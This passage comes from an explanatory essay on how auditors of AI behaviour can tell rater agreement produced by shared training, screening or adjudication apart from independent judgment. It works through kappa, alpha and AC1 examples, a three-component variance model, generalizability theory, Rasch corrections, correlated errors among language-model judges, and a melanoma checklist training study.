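# Separating Trained Consensus from Independent Judgment in Audits of AI Behaviour

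## What rater agreement means in an audit of AI behaviour

An audit of AI behaviour measures how often a model's responses meet a written standard. Some rules are easy to check, such as one that limits a reply to one sentence. But many of the rules that AI developers publish concern tact, balance or honesty, and auditors rely on raters, who may be people or language models, to judge whether each response complies. Audits often cite agreement among raters as evidence that readers can trust the verdicts. Raters may agree because the standard is clear, or because their training taught them to read it in a way that other people would not. Much of the best evidence on how to distinguish these two explanations comes from medicine, grant review and content analysis (the systematic coding of texts).

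Suppose an auditor must report how often a model breaks the rule "be honest without being needlessly harsh". The wording is invented, but it is close to that of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public account of how its Claude models should behave, which says that Claude's honesty should be "tactful" and that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". A user sends the model the opening chapters of a novel that will go to literary agents on Monday. The model replies that the opening is dull and that no agent will read past page ten, then explains what to cut. Rater A records a breach because the remark about agents hurts and adds nothing the user can act on. Rater B records compliance because the user was about to send the novel out and needed to hear it. Both raters have read the response correctly, but they disagree about what "needlessly" covers, and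 the audit's result depends on that word. If Rater A finds 45 breaches in 100 responses and Rater B finds 35, the auditor has two possible figures and no obvious way to choose between them.

### From the written standard to the reported figure

Rating projects usually handle such differences through a fixed sequence of steps, and an auditor can measure agreement at several of them. Ariel and Laban (2026) document one such sequence in detail in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They wrote 230 requests for advice or support, collected 4,134 responses from 18 models, and scored how often the models gave comfort instead of help, or unwanted advice instead of comfort.

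Audits usually start from a published standard for how a model should behave. Ariel and Laban wrote their own, with three questions that raters answer on a scale from 0 to 3: whether the response advanced the user's goal, whether it addressed the facts standing in the way, and whether reassurance replaced substance.

Developer guidelines are further instructions on applying the standard, with worked examples and rulings on hard cases. They may be private even where the standard is public. Under the heading "Directness is not a penalty", Ariel and Laban's manual allows a blunt reply to earn full marks. A reply whose only substance is "talk to your doctor" scores 1 out of 3 for advancing the goal, except in an emergency. A rater who can't decide between two neighbouring scores gives the lower one. The ruling on directness would probably settle the dispute over the novel in Rater B's favour,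 whereas a manual that counted every discouraging forecast as needless would settle it in Rater A's. To learn how far the standard alone guides raters, an auditor has to measure agreement before they see any such rulings.

Raters then try the guidelines on practice items. In Ariel and Laban's procedure, both raters separately score the same ten responses, then hold a calibration session, where they compare verdicts and settle how to apply the standard. They discuss every gap of two points or more and agree on how to interpret recurring ambiguities. The practice scores measure how well raters agree after reading the guidelines but before discussing them, and separate scores on fresh items measure how well they agree after the session.

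Raters then score the main set independently. Ariel and Laban's raters work in batches of at most 20 responses and may not discuss scores until they have finished, since coordination would invalidate the agreement figure. Most published agreement figures come from this stage. They describe within-pool agreement, which is agreement between raters in the same pool, a group with the same recruitment, instructions and training.

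Adjudication settles the remaining disagreements, by discussion or by a further person's ruling. Ariel and Laban's manual requires it when two raters' scores differ by two points or more. The raters exchange scores and written reasons, then agree on a final score, which may be one neither of them gave. Adjudicated items always count as agreements, so an agreement figure calculated afterwards gives no information about them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media commentary, therefore reports its annotators' agreement from before they resolved their differences.

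Researchers often use the adjudicated verdict as a reference label, which they treat as correct when scoring other raters for accuracy. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests language models against professional codes of ethics, compares an automated judge with the adjudicated human label and treats agreement among the human annotators as a separate measure. The two can differ widely, since a judge may match the final labels well even when the annotators disagreed on many items before adjudication.

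An audit usually ends by reporting a rate of compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI produces one for its Model Spec, the company's public standard. Each of the 596 test prompts has a short rubric on what compliance means in that case. People labelled hypothetical responses, and reviewers examined each mismatch between label and rubric to see whether the rubric, the grading model or the human label was wrong. The grading model then scored real responses, and compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The post gives no figure for agreement between the human labellers.

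### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who lean heavily towards one verdict, because they would often coincide even if they judged at random. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that luck would produce given how often the raters use each verdict. The commonest for two raters is Cohen's kappa. Suppose the 100 responses from the opening case come out like this:

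| | Rater B: breach | Rater B: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: breach** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **Rater A: compliant** | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The raters agree on 30 breaches and 50 compliant responses, so observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. For expected agreement, imagine that each rater keeps the same totals but hands out the verdicts at random. Both would say "breach" with probability 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575, and both would say "compliant" with probability 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.3575. Together that makes 0.515. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

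κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.285 / 0.485 ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the conventional scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that these thresholds are not universally accepted.

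Chance agreement is an assumption, because nobody observes how the raters would have behaved at random. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the expected figure is calculated from a model of how raters would assign verdicts, and that different measures use different models. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, calculates the expected disagreement from all raters' pooled verdicts, and works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts. Gwet's AC1 also uses the pooled share of each verdict, but its expected agreement falls towards zero as one verdict comes to dominate, whereas kappa's rises towards one.

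With two raters, alpha and kappa usually have similar values, but James is slightly wrong to call them mathematically equivalent when the data are complete. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items and alpha is 0.095. Kappa for the same verdicts is 0.091.

The choice between kappa and AC1 matters far more when one verdict is rare, as breaches often are in a well-behaved model. In another example with 100 responses, both raters find a breach in one, Rater A alone finds five more, Rater B alone finds three more, and both pass the other 91.

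| | Breaches common | Breaches rare |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 0.515 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Expected agreement (AC1) | 0.48 | 0.095 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Raw agreement has risen, but kappa has fallen sharply. Two raters who pass 94 and 96 responses out of 100 would agree on about 90 by chance. That leaves less than ten percentage points for agreement above chance, and these raters achieved less than two. If one rater gives every item the same verdict, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is zero, whatever the other rater does. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports such a result, in which raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00.

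Lopsided verdicts are common in AI safety evaluations, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they asked three people to judge 60 responses against statements from OpenAI's published Model Spec. The three pairs of raters had kappas of 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023, and Ahmed and colleagues attributed the low values to most responses being compliant.

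That explanation is reasonable, but it does not show that the raters agreed about breaches. With two possible verdicts, a kappa near zero means that the raters saw breaches in the same responses about as often as if they had placed their breach verdicts at random. In the rare-breach example, at least one rater saw a breach in nine responses, and both saw a breach in only one of those. The AC1 of 0.91 comes almost entirely from the 91 responses in which neither rater saw a breach. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa, because it changes the underlying model and therefore the quantity being studied. An audit that counts breaches should therefore print the full two-by-two table, so that readers can calculate any of these measures and see how often the raters agreed on breaches.

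### Stability, replicability and accuracy

A high coefficient does not by itself show which kind of reliability it demonstrates. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds. Stability means that one rater gives the same verdicts when judging the same items again. Replicability means that different raters, working independently from the same instructions, give the same verdicts. Accuracy means that verdicts match a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks evidence of accuracy highest and of stability lowest.

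Stability is too weak a standard for an audit, because Rater A may call the reply about the novel a breach every time and still be the only rater who thinks so. The same limit applies when a model acts as judge. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores from one grading model, which evens out variation between runs but doesn't test whether a different grader would agree.

Measuring the raters' accuracy would be ideal, but it requires a reference label that can be trusted independently of the raters, and a rule about needless harshness rarely has one. An adjudicated label does not solve this problem, because it comes from the same pool of raters whose judgment is in question. Krippendorff observes that trusted standards are rare in the coding of texts generally, and concludes that replicability is the measure of choice.

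An audit also needs replicability, but replicability is always relative to a particular set of instructions. When an audit states that a model breaks a published rule in 35% of cases, readers will take this as a claim about the rule. But the raters may have worked from the rule, a private manual and an afternoon's discussion, and strong agreement among them shows only that people who shared all of this reach similar verdicts. Ariel and Laban scored all the responses themselves, and they concede that co-authors who developed a rubric together will agree highly "almost by construction". So they recruited two outside raters online to score 191 of the responses. On whether reassurance crowded out substance, the outsiders' average scores agreed with Ariel and Laban's at 0.82, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. This is cross-pool agreement, meaning agreement between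 different pools of raters on the same items. But the outsiders used scoring guides and worked examples from Ariel and Laban's manual, so the figure shows that new raters can use the manual to reach similar scores. It doesn't show how people without the manual would have scored the responses.

Two terms mark the difference at issue. Trained consensus is agreement that arises from shared training, discussion or adjudication. An independent judgment is a verdict that a rater reaches without contact with the other raters or with the training whose effect is under test. Trained consensus need not be wrong, since training may simply have made the standard clearer. Krippendorff sets strict conditions on the data from which anyone may infer replicability, but an auditor can also look for the effect of training directly, with four checks:

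- Measure the raters' agreement before and after training, to see how much of it the training produced.
- Add a held-out pool, raters with no training or different training who stay away from the main pool's discussions, and compare its verdicts on the same items.
- Withhold the developer's guidelines from some raters while giving them the published standard, to see which verdicts depend on the guidelines.
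- Recalculate the audit's conclusion from each set of verdicts, to see whether the breach rate, the ranking of models or the finding of compliance survives the change of raters.

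## Why the same agreement can have different causes

Strong agreement among raters is evidence about a rule only if nothing else would have made them agree. Krippendorff's conditions for inferring replicability rule out most other causes. Raters must work separately, without communicating about the task, and all have the same written instructions, "and only these". Their qualifications must be common enough that a researcher could replace any of them. There must also be enough raters to represent the people who will rely on the results, and two may be too few. Krippendorff allows training, but the researcher must be able to pass on that training, the criteria for selecting raters, and any understandings the raters came to share to a team that wants to repeat the work elsewhere.

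Krippendorff also lists practices that raise agreement without making the verdicts easier to replicate. For example, a trainer explaining the rule about needless harshness may remark that predictions of rejection are always needless. The raters will then agree about the reply to the novelist, but another team with the same manual won't know about the remark. Raters who discuss an unclear instruction may settle on a reading that a different group would not have chosen. Resolving disputed items by consensus before measuring agreement also inflates the figure. Choosing raters who know each other well, or who have a stake in the result, can raise agreement too, because they may lean the same way for reasons unrelated to the response.

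A typical rating project breaks these conditions when it holds a calibration session. The project can fix this by writing every ruling from the session into the guidelines and giving the revised text to raters who did not attend. If the new raters agree with each other and with the original pool as closely as the original raters agreed among themselves, the text is enough to convey the rulings. If they don't, some of the original agreement probably depended on things people said in the session that nobody wrote down.

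### Screening and pay

Agreement can also rise without anyone learning anything. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants for a rating job think a prediction of rejection is needlessly harsh, and 40 do not. Two applicants picked at random will agree about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the developer then sets a qualifying test whose answer key treats such predictions as acceptable, and hires only the applicants who follow the key, everyone in the pool will agree, although nobody has changed their mind. A second pool that passed the same test will agree with the first, so a held-out pool needs different screening as well as different training.

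In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that projects often choose annotators based on their speed, their past accuracy and how rarely they disagree with others. They argue that high scores on the standard agreement measures require removing divergent annotators or labels. That is too strong, since a clear rule can also produce high scores, but removal does raise agreement. In *Validity, Agreement, Consensuality and Annotated Data Quality*, Baledent, Mathet and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier project whose agreement rose enough to count as reliable after it dropped the annotators who differed most from the rest.

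Pay can also lead raters who never meet to agree. Munir and colleagues describe workers who fear losing their pay, so they suppress their own views and try to guess "what the requester wants". If they all guess alike, their agreement measures how predictable the requester is. Comparing agreement before and after training would not reveal this, because the same incentive is present both times. An auditor who recruits a held-out pool of raters can avoid the problem by paying them a flat rate regardless of their verdicts.

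Munir and colleagues also found that when people check a model's labels instead of writing their own, they tend to confirm plausible ones because disagreeing takes more effort. Two raters who see a grading model's verdict before giving their own may therefore agree with each other because of the model.

### A model with three components

A simple model shows why one agreement figure cannot distinguish a clearer standard from a local convention. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that raters score how badly each response breaks the rule, and that each score is a sum of three parts:

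rating = item component + pool convention + individual noise

The item component is what raters in every pool see in the response, and its variance across responses is T. The pool convention is the adjustment that all members of one pool make to that response because of what they learned together, and its variance is C. Individual noise, with variance E, covers everything specific to one rater, including lapses of attention and a personal reading of "needlessly". The model assumes that the three parts are unrelated and that different pools have unrelated conventions.

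Each rater's scores then have a variance of T + C + E. Two raters from the same pool share the item component and the convention, so their scores have a covariance of T + C. Raters from different pools share only the item component, so their covariance is T. Dividing each covariance by the variance gives the correlations:

within-pool correlation = (T + C) / (T + C + E)

cross-pool correlation = T / (T + C + E)

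| | T | C | E | Within-pool correlation | Cross-pool correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After training that clarifies the standard | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After training that adds a convention | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The total variance is 10 in every row, and both kinds of training remove four units of individual noise. In the clarifying case, raters may have overlooked that the rule forbids only harshness that serves no purpose. Once a trainer points this out, they look for a purpose in every reply, and raters taught the same rule by a different trainer would do the same. In the convention case, the trainer tells raters that any prediction of failure is a breach. They become just as consistent with each other, but a different trainer might have told them the opposite.

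Correlation is close to the kappa that auditors usually report. For yes-or-no verdicts the two are equal if both raters find breaches equally often. In the opening example, where the raters found 45 and 35 breaches, the correlation is 0.60 and kappa is 0.59. But correlation doesn't change if one pool scores every response a point more harshly than another, even though their reported breach rates may then differ a great deal. An auditor therefore has to compare the pools' breach rates as well as their agreement.

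Hiring more raters from the same pool does not remove a convention. Suppose an audit averages the scores of ten raters from one pool, which cuts the noise variance from 3 to 0.3. In the convention case, two such panels from the same pool would correlate at 7 / 7.3, or 0.96. Panels from different pools would correlate at 3 / 7.3, or 0.41, and adding more raters could not raise that above 3 / 7, or 0.43. A large panel would make the audit look almost perfectly reliable while leaving most of the disagreement between pools in place.

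### What each check can separate

Measuring agreement before and after training shows how far individual noise has fallen. It does not show whether the training clarified the standard or added a convention, because within-pool correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.70 in both cases. Transcripts of the training sessions can help to tell which happened.

With a held-out pool that has its own trainer, auditors can measure the cross-pool correlation, which estimates T as a share of the total. Subtracting the cross-pool correlation from the within-pool correlation gives the share due to convention, which is 0.40 in the third row of the table and zero in the other two. Cross-replication measures similarly compare agreement between pools with agreement within them.

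A held-out pool of untrained raters is harder to interpret. In the convention case, trained and untrained raters share three units of variance and correlate at 0.30. In the clarifying case, the correlation depends on what training changed. If training drew attention to a feature of the responses that untrained raters miss altogether, the two groups still share only three units and again correlate at 0.30. If untrained raters notice the same features less consistently, the correlation is the square root of 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.46. Low agreement between trained and untrained raters is therefore compatible with excellent training. Untrained raters show whether an ordinary reader of the rule would reach the audit's verdicts, which matters when the audit is meant for the public. To distinguish clarification from convention, an auditor also needs raters who were trained separately.

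An auditor can test whether the developer's guidelines affect raters' verdicts by withholding them from one group. If the groups differ in no other way, any difference between their verdicts beyond chance comes from the guidelines and not from screening, pay or a persuasive colleague. The auditor can then look up the rulings behind the items on which the verdicts differed. The comparison doesn't show whether a ruling clarifies the standard or adds to it, for the same reason as with untrained raters.

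Recalculating the audit's conclusion shows whether a convention matters for the claim, though it doesn't estimate any of the three components. A convention that adds five breaches per hundred responses to every model raises the reported rates but doesn't change the models' ranking. If one model predicts failure more often than the others, however, the same convention could move it to the bottom of the ranking.

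### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, a general framework for this problem from educational and psychological measurement, divides the variance in scores among its sources. Features of the procedure that could have been different, such as the raters or the test questions, are called facets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the theory to AI evaluation. When several models answer the same items and several raters score the answers, the variance has seven components: one each for models, items and raters, and four for their interactions. A generalizability coefficient is the share of variance due to real differences between the things measured. Once researchers have estimated the components, they can calculate how many items and raters they need to reach a chosen coefficient.

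That calculation covers only the facets that varied in the data. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, examines what happens when a facet has a single condition, which he calls "the problem of one". His example is an essay test in which every candidate answers the same question and several raters mark the answers. Some candidates happen to suit that question. With only one question, nobody can separate this luck from writing ability, so the usual formula counts both as ability:

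coefficient as usually calculated = (ability + luck with the question) / total

coefficient intended = ability / total

Each word in the formulas stands for a variance, and the total includes the rater error. The formulas are those of the three-component model, with ability replacing T and luck with the question replacing C. An audit with a single rater pool has the same problem, because every verdict comes from one course of training. Brennan describes a hypothetical test with two types of question and one question of each type. The coefficient is 0.92 if those questions are treated as the only possible ones, but the correct figure is 0.78 if other versions of the test would use different questions of the same types.

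Brennan warns that repeating the study does not help if each repetition has the same flaw. A testing company may report high correlations between raters in dozens of analyses, each with a different question, but each correlation includes test-takers' luck with the question. Similarly, a developer who reports high within-pool agreement for ten separate pools has not shown that any two of the pools agree with each other. A second study does help if it includes at least two conditions of the hidden facet, and Brennan notes that it can be smaller than the main one. In an audit, a small held-out pool could judge a sample of the main pool's items.

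Clauser, Clyman and Swanson (1999), in *Components of Rater Error in a Complex Performance Assessment*, studied 15 raters and about 400 medical students. They included the raters' committee as a facet in the analysis, so differences between committees appear as a separate source of error.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that acts as judge. Brennan points out that the results for an automated essay scorer can't be separated from the marked essays it was trained on. He recommends retraining the scorer on other sets of essays, both from the same population of candidates and from different groups. A model judge that works from one prompt and one set of example verdicts has the same weakness. An auditor could test for this by having different people write the prompt and choose the examples.

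In generalizability theory, T and C also depend on the claim being tested, so they are not fixed properties of the raters. Brennan insists that researchers state which conditions they would accept as substitutes for those they used, because the correct coefficient depends on that choice. Suppose two pools of raters have different trainers but the same developer guidelines. If the claim is about the guidelines, all the agreement that the guidelines produce belongs in T. If the claim is about the published standard, an auditor would also have to accept raters who worked from other reasonable guidelines, and some of the same agreement would move into C.

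### Models of rater effects

Psychometricians use other models to look for patterns in how individual raters behave. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes four. Severe raters consistently score lower than others, and lenient raters score higher. Raters with a central tendency avoid the ends of the scale. A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their scores on separate criteria. Rater bias, in the technical sense, is severity that changes with the situation, such as the type of task.

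The commonest correction for severity is the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, state it for ratings of AI output. For any two neighbouring scores, it gives the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose the higher one:

log odds = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

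A rater who is one unit more severe has about 0.37 times the odds of giving the same output the higher score. Fitting the model to all the ratings at once gives an estimate of each output's quality that adjusts for how severe its raters were.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of 639 news articles on four criteria. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. Three raters were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. In the raw averages, one system trained with human feedback scored just below a system trained on human-written summaries. A related model without rater terms reversed their order, and the rankings shifted further when the analysis accounted for each rater's severity and use of the scale.

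These corrections compare raters with each other, so they miss what all the raters share. If everyone in a pool marks down predictions of failure by one unit, the lower scores will appear in the Rasch model as lower quality. A convention is in effect what Eckes calls rater bias, but shared by a whole pool. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research in which large rater effects were rare among the highly trained career raters of big testing companies, who are mostly "aligned on a rubric". Raters who share a strong convention would also look uniform. An auditor could model the convention by adding a term for each pool's reaction to particular features of a response, if both pools rate some of the same responses. Without this overlap, the auditor could not tell a harsh pool from a bad batch of responses.

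A single rater can look reliable because of a halo effect, in which one overall impression shapes all its scores, whether or not that impression is right. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared 330 language-model raters that scored people's symptoms of depression. Raters usually gave consistent scores across symptoms, with a median of 0.91 on a standard index of internal consistency, but a rater's consistency had almost no relation to how well its scores identified people with depression (a correlation of 0.02). Agreement across different wordings of the instructions and agreement between repeated runs were much better signs of accuracy, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76. How useful agreement is as a sign of accuracy therefore depends on what varied between the ratings.

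### Errors that every pool shares

Comparing pools reveals a convention only if the pools do not share it. If one person trains both pools and gives both the ruling on predictions of failure, their conventions are the same, and the cross-pool correlation in the third row of the table rises from 0.30 to 0.70. If half of the convention's variance comes from a common source, such as a widely used training manual, the correlation is 0.50. Cross-pool agreement is therefore only an upper limit on how much of the agreement comes from the standard itself.

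A bias common to all pools is part of T, and no comparison between the pools removes it. Baledent and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that has right answers. They asked students in their twenties to guess the ages of people in 100 photographs, who ranged from three months to 97 years old. The 42 students who finished guessed, on average, too high for young people and too low for old people. They had no training, annotation experience or shared manual, so a second group of students would probably have made the same errors. Baledent and colleagues concluded that good agreement does not guarantee access to the truth.

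Baledent and colleagues also tested whether removing dissenters would improve accuracy. They repeatedly removed the student whose departure would most reduce the group's disagreement, recalculating after each removal. The first 15 or so students removed were mostly the least accurate, and the group's average error fell. After the sixteenth removal it rose slightly. The most accurate student was removed 25th, or tenth under a simpler method that ranked everyone once at the start. The small groups that remained at the end were still fairly accurate. Screening out dissenters can thus remove careless raters, but an auditor cannot tell from agreement alone when it has begun to remove good ones. Baledent and colleagues recommend establishing correct answers for at least part of the data. For a rule about tact, an auditor could do this only for the clearest cases, which are the least likely to expose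 a convention.

Language models that serve as judges share errors on a larger scale. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave ten judges, built from five open-weight models, pairs of responses with a known preferred answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

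More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on 91–93% of the pairs in one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for three Gemini models from a single company. Adding a grading model from a second company may therefore not give an auditor an independent judgment. Frontier and open-weight judges shared few errors, and combining them raised the equivalent number of independent judges on that dataset from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judges on one dataset and more accurate on the other.

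*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task of deciding whether texts contradict each other. Its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On those items, 51% of the errors were false reports of a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of all the correct labels. The judges thus shared a leaning towards reporting contradictions, much as a group of people might share a convention. Both studies could detect this kind of pattern only because they had reference labels.

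### When the standard has to be taught

A developer might object that this argument treats training as a source of error. A standard for AI behaviour consists partly of rules and definitions that someone has chosen, and people can't apply these without being taught them. Judges study law for years before they decide cases, and if they agree with each other while members of the public do not, hardly anyone concludes that the judges' agreement is spurious. On this view, raters who know how the developer defines "needlessly harsh" are better informed than those who have to guess, and the conventions they share are like legal precedents.

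The objection is right about untrained raters. They may disagree with trained raters because training clarified the standard, and Krippendorff's conditions permit training. But the comparison with law also shows what the developer still has to demonstrate.

The first requirement is that other people can teach the standard. Law students at different universities learn from the same statutes and published judgments, and they can reach similar answers without sharing a teacher. A developer can test for this by giving its training materials to an outside trainer, who uses them to train a new pool of raters. If the new raters agree with the original raters about as well as the original raters agree with each other, the materials are enough to reproduce the verdicts. If they don't, the original agreement depended on the people who ran the training or on how the developer chose its raters.

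Guidelines can be perfectly teachable and still replace the published standard instead of interpreting it. A manual could state that every prediction of failure is a breach, and any number of pools could learn to apply that ruling consistently. They would then agree on what the manual says, even though the published rule forbids only needless harshness. The developer therefore needs to show that its rulings follow from the published text. It could ask people who know the text and have no stake in the result to write their own rulings on the same hard cases before seeing the developer's. Where several rulings are equally reasonable, the developer may choose one, as a court or legislature does, but the audit should then present its result as a finding about the rule as the developer interpreted it.

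Developer guidelines also differ from law in that they may be kept private. Judges usually have to give reasons, and the losing side can read the precedents and appeal. The company that writes the guidelines may want its model to pass, and if it doesn't publish them, outsiders can't repeat the raters' training or check whether the rulings favour the model. The audit then supports only a claim about how often the model breaks the rule as one pool of raters learned to apply it.

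## Agreement measured before and after training

The simplest of the four checks compares agreement within one pool of raters before and after training. In the three-component model, the two figures alone cannot show whether training gave the raters a clearer standard or a convention, but they do show how much of the final agreement was missing before training. Some studies also recorded how the raters' verdicts changed, or compared the verdicts with a result the raters did not help produce.

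### The PROBAST experiment

PROBAST is a checklist for medical studies that develop or test prediction models, which estimate a person's risk of an illness. Raters use it to judge how likely a study's flaws are to have distorted its results. Guided by 20 questions, they rate four domains (participants, predictors, outcome and analysis) as low, unclear or high risk. The overall rating is the worst of the four. As in many AI audits, the standard is public, but raters have to decide what its terms mean in each case.

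Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, tested whether training makes raters more consistent in using the PROBAST checklist. Their six raters were epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts, none of whom had used PROBAST before. After receiving the published instructions, the raters independently judged 20 studies, picked at random from 42 that predicted the risk of melanoma. They then went through every item of the checklist in training sessions and spent two four-hour meetings settling their disagreements about the 20 studies. Two co-authors from outside the panel decided three cases on which the raters could not agree. The rulings went into a manual for melanoma studies, which the raters used to judge the other 22.

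Before training, the six raters' AC1 for the overall verdict was 0.071, barely better than chance. After training it was 0.476, a gain of 0.405 (95% confidence interval 0.149 to 0.630). AC1 also rose significantly for outcome and analysis, but hardly changed for participants and predictors. In the first batch, the AC1 of individual pairs of raters ranged from −0.265 to 0.873 on the overall verdict, so a project with only two raters could have reported very different starting agreement depending on which two it used.

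The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Kaiser and colleagues gave averages across the 15 pairs of raters for both AC1 and Cohen's kappa:

| | AC1 before | AC1 after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.357 | 0.464 | 0.167 | 0.396 |
| Predictors | 0.284 | 0.297 | 0.019 | 0.171 |
| Outcome | 0.534 | 0.776 | 0.183 | 0.310 |
| Analysis | 0.142 | 0.298 | 0.134 | 0.287 |
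| Overall | 0.098 | 0.474 | 0.132 | 0.261 |

Agreement on the overall verdict improved more than agreement on any of the four domains when measured by AC1. Kappa for the overall verdict rose by only 0.129, however, which was less than it did for three of the domains. The participants domain had the largest gain in kappa.

Changes in how often raters gave each verdict explain part of the difference. In the outcome domain, 68% of ratings were "low" before training and 85% afterwards. Raw agreement rose from 64% to 81%, but raters who say "low" more often also agree more often by chance. Based on the average kappas, chance agreement rose from roughly 56% to 72%, so raw agreement exceeded chance by eight or nine percentage points both times. The raters may have learned that the usual ways of diagnosing melanoma carry little risk of bias, or the second batch may have contained more studies with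 a sound outcome measure. Kaiser and colleagues report that the two batches had similar overall verdicts, but because the studies were different, we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right for this domain.

#### The group's consensus as the reference label

Kaiser and colleagues had no external answer key, so they treated the group's consensus verdicts as correct and measured each rater's agreement with them. All six raters agreed more with the consensus on the overall verdict after training. The same pattern held in every domain, with a few exceptions, and Kaiser and colleagues say it made them "confident that the consensus decisions were correct".

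The inference is weak because the consensus was not independent of the raters. They settled the first 20 studies together, turned the results into rules, applied those rules to the next 22 and then met again to settle what was left. A group that had adopted a mistaken rule would have shown the same improvement. Before training, three raters agreed fairly well with the group's later verdicts (AC1 of 0.479 to 0.694), while two agreed with them less often than expected by chance (−0.313 and −0.256). If those two had persuaded the group, they might have looked like the accurate raters.

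The individual figures also show that combining several criteria into one verdict can hide disagreement. After training, Rater 5 moved further from the consensus in three of the four domains but closer to it on the overall verdict, where AC1 rose from −0.256 to 0.392. This is possible because the consensus rated 34 of the 42 studies high-risk, and one bad domain is enough for that rating, so two raters can reach it for different reasons. In an AI audit, two raters may similarly record a breach when one objects to the tone of a reply and the other to a factual error. Agreement on the separate criteria is therefore better evidence that raters read the standard in the same way than agreement on the overall verdict.

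Kaiser and colleagues don't claim that their training would lead other people to the same verdicts. They write that each group develops its own standard through discussion, so even when one group agrees closely, other raters may be "calibrated" differently and reach different ratings. They recommend that reviewers publish their own guidance along with the checklist. For an audit, this would mean publishing the developer guidelines.

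### What trainers pass on besides the written instructions

A published manual may still leave out some of what raters learned. Kaiser and colleagues note that, beyond the decision rules, a group develops a shared sense of when to give a low or high rating. Bernts and Hak (1993), in *Codeertraining* (Dutch for "coder training"), looked for this kind of learning in transcripts and presented five extracts from conversations between a researcher and two coders (people who sort answers to open-ended survey questions into categories).

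The extracts suggested to Bernts and Hak that training socialises coders into practical rules that are independent of the instructions, as well as helping them understand the ideas behind the coding scheme. They therefore warned that the apparent success of training, which researchers usually attribute to this understanding, may be a "training artifact". In that case, the coders' agreement is real but is not evidence that they understood the scheme, because the training would have produced it anyway. In an audit, a trainer's unrecorded remark that predictions of rejection are always needless would produce agreement in the same way.

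Five extracts and two coders are enough to show that such rules exist, but not how much of the agreement comes from them. Bernts and Hak asked for stricter controls on training. An auditor could record the calibration sessions and compare each ruling with the written text. Some rulings will repeat the text, and others will resolve an ambiguity in it. A ruling with no basis in the text is the clearest sign of a training artifact. If the auditor also notes which practice items led to each ruling, they can check whether the later gains in agreement came mainly from items of the same kind.

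### Several rounds of training

Measuring agreement in every round of training is more informative than a single comparison, but only if the task stays the same. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, measured agreement over four rounds. Two annotators with expertise in psychology read conversations in which people sought emotional support, and labelled each of the help-seeker's utterances with one of nine categories. Seven were levels of psychological defence, from acting on impulse to mature strategies such as humour, and the other two were for utterances with no defence or too little context. After each round of ten conversations, the annotators discussed their disagreements and updated the codebook.

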